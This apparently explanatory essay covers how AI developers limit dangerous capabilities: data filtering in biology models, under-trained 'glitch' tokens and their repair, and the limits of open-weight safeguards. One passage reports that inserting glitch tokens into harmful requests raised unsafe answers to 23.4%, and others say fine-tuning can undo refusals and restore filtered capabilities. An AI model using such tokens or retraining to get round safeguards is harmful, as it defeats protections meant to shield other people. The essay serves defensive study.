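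Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls safeguards such as training-data filtering "uniquely durable", because later users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But they can still teach it to the model, so filtering mainly makes the capability harder to obtain.

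### Leftover entries in a model's vocabulary

Unlike the rest of a model, its vocabulary is a list of parts, and some of them are unused. Before a model processes text, a program called a *tokenizer* divides the text into tokens from this fixed list. Developers usually build the list first, by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining pairs that often occur together in a sample of text. They then train the model, often on different text.

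If a token is common in the text used to build a model's tokenizer but rare or absent in the model's training text, training gives little or no meaning to the row of numbers that represents it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens *under-trained*. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a prompt contains an under-trained token, the model may be unable to repeat it or may produce nonsense.

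Land and Bartolo looked for tokens with unusual rows of numbers, then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious ones. They found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A major cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while a version of OLMo that used the same tokenizer with different training data had 178.

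Anyone who can send the model text can reach these tokens by typing the right string. Other entries are closer to dead code, because the tokenizer never produces them. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 such entries, all emoji.

Unlike a dormant feature, an under-trained token contains no hidden ability. It is a risk because it makes the model behave unpredictably, which can break a program that relies on the output or weaken the model's safeguards.

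#### Do current models still have them?

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as *glitch tokens*. A token counted if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The results show that current open-weight models still handle some tokens badly. They don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because this test was much broader than the earlier ones. They also don't show how many tokens are under-trained, because a model can fail to spell a token that appeared often in its training data.

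The evidence for the leading closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on users' posts. The post about Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes strange replies to a short, apparently incomplete prompt made of ordinary words. The poster thinks the model was trying to complete the prompt, an explanation that does not involve under-trained tokens.

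Glitch tokens can affect safety. When Tang and colleagues added them to harmful requests, the models they tested gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. After a repair, this rate fell to 6.1%.

#### Why deleting them can backfire

Tang and colleagues tried to repair a Qwen3.8 model by stopping its tokenizer from forming the faulty tokens. They ran into the same difficulty as the developers of debloating tools, because the tokenizer builds long tokens from shorter ones and may need a faulty token to build a good one. For example, it built the normal token "Infrastructure" from the faulty "rastructure". Without "rastructure", it split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the test on that word.

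Deleting the last joining rule for every faulty token repaired 41% of them but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens far outnumbered faulty ones, the share of faulty tokens in the vocabulary rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

The method that worked left the tokenizer unchanged and used a separate program to replace each known faulty token in a prompt with shorter tokens that spelled the same text. This repaired an average of 85% of the faulty tokens across the ten models and did not break any normal ones. The faulty tokens remained in the vocabulary, but prompts no longer reached those that had a replacement.

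### Where the comparison with software fails

Even a vocabulary entry was hard to delete cleanly, and most capabilities don't have an entry of their own. The biology used to develop a vaccine overlaps with the biology used to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* reported no damage in subjects unrelated to biology, which is little evidence about whether neighbouring research would suffer. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test as their target and did not try to settle where the boundary between useful and dangerous biology should lie.

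Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no specialist knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If so, a developer can remove the documents that teach the scientific knowledge, but has no particular set of documents to remove to prevent rudeness or harmful compliance.

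No one can list all of a model's capabilities the way Howard could count the services on a Windows machine, because a model that fails a test might still pass with a prompt that nobody has tried. Greenblatt and colleagues say this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. Fine-tuning is a better test than prompting alone, but it may not reveal a hidden ability that exceeds what the testers can demonstrate. Developers also don't know in detail which training material produces which capability, so they can't infer a complete list from the data.

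The idea of an attack surface implies an intruder without authority over the system, but someone who downloads an open-weight model controls that copy and may change it as they like. If they restore a dangerous capability, the likely victims are other people, and the developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

When users can reach a model only through its developer's service, they can send prompts but cannot freely change the parameters, so it matters much less that fine-tuning can easily undo refusals. Refusal training still has to withstand clever prompts, but the developer can also monitor requests, block answers and replace the model.

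A developer that offers a model as a service can also give different users different capabilities. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model may consult only for trusted users. The model can use information from the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but here would let a vaccine researcher get an answer that the public version could not give.
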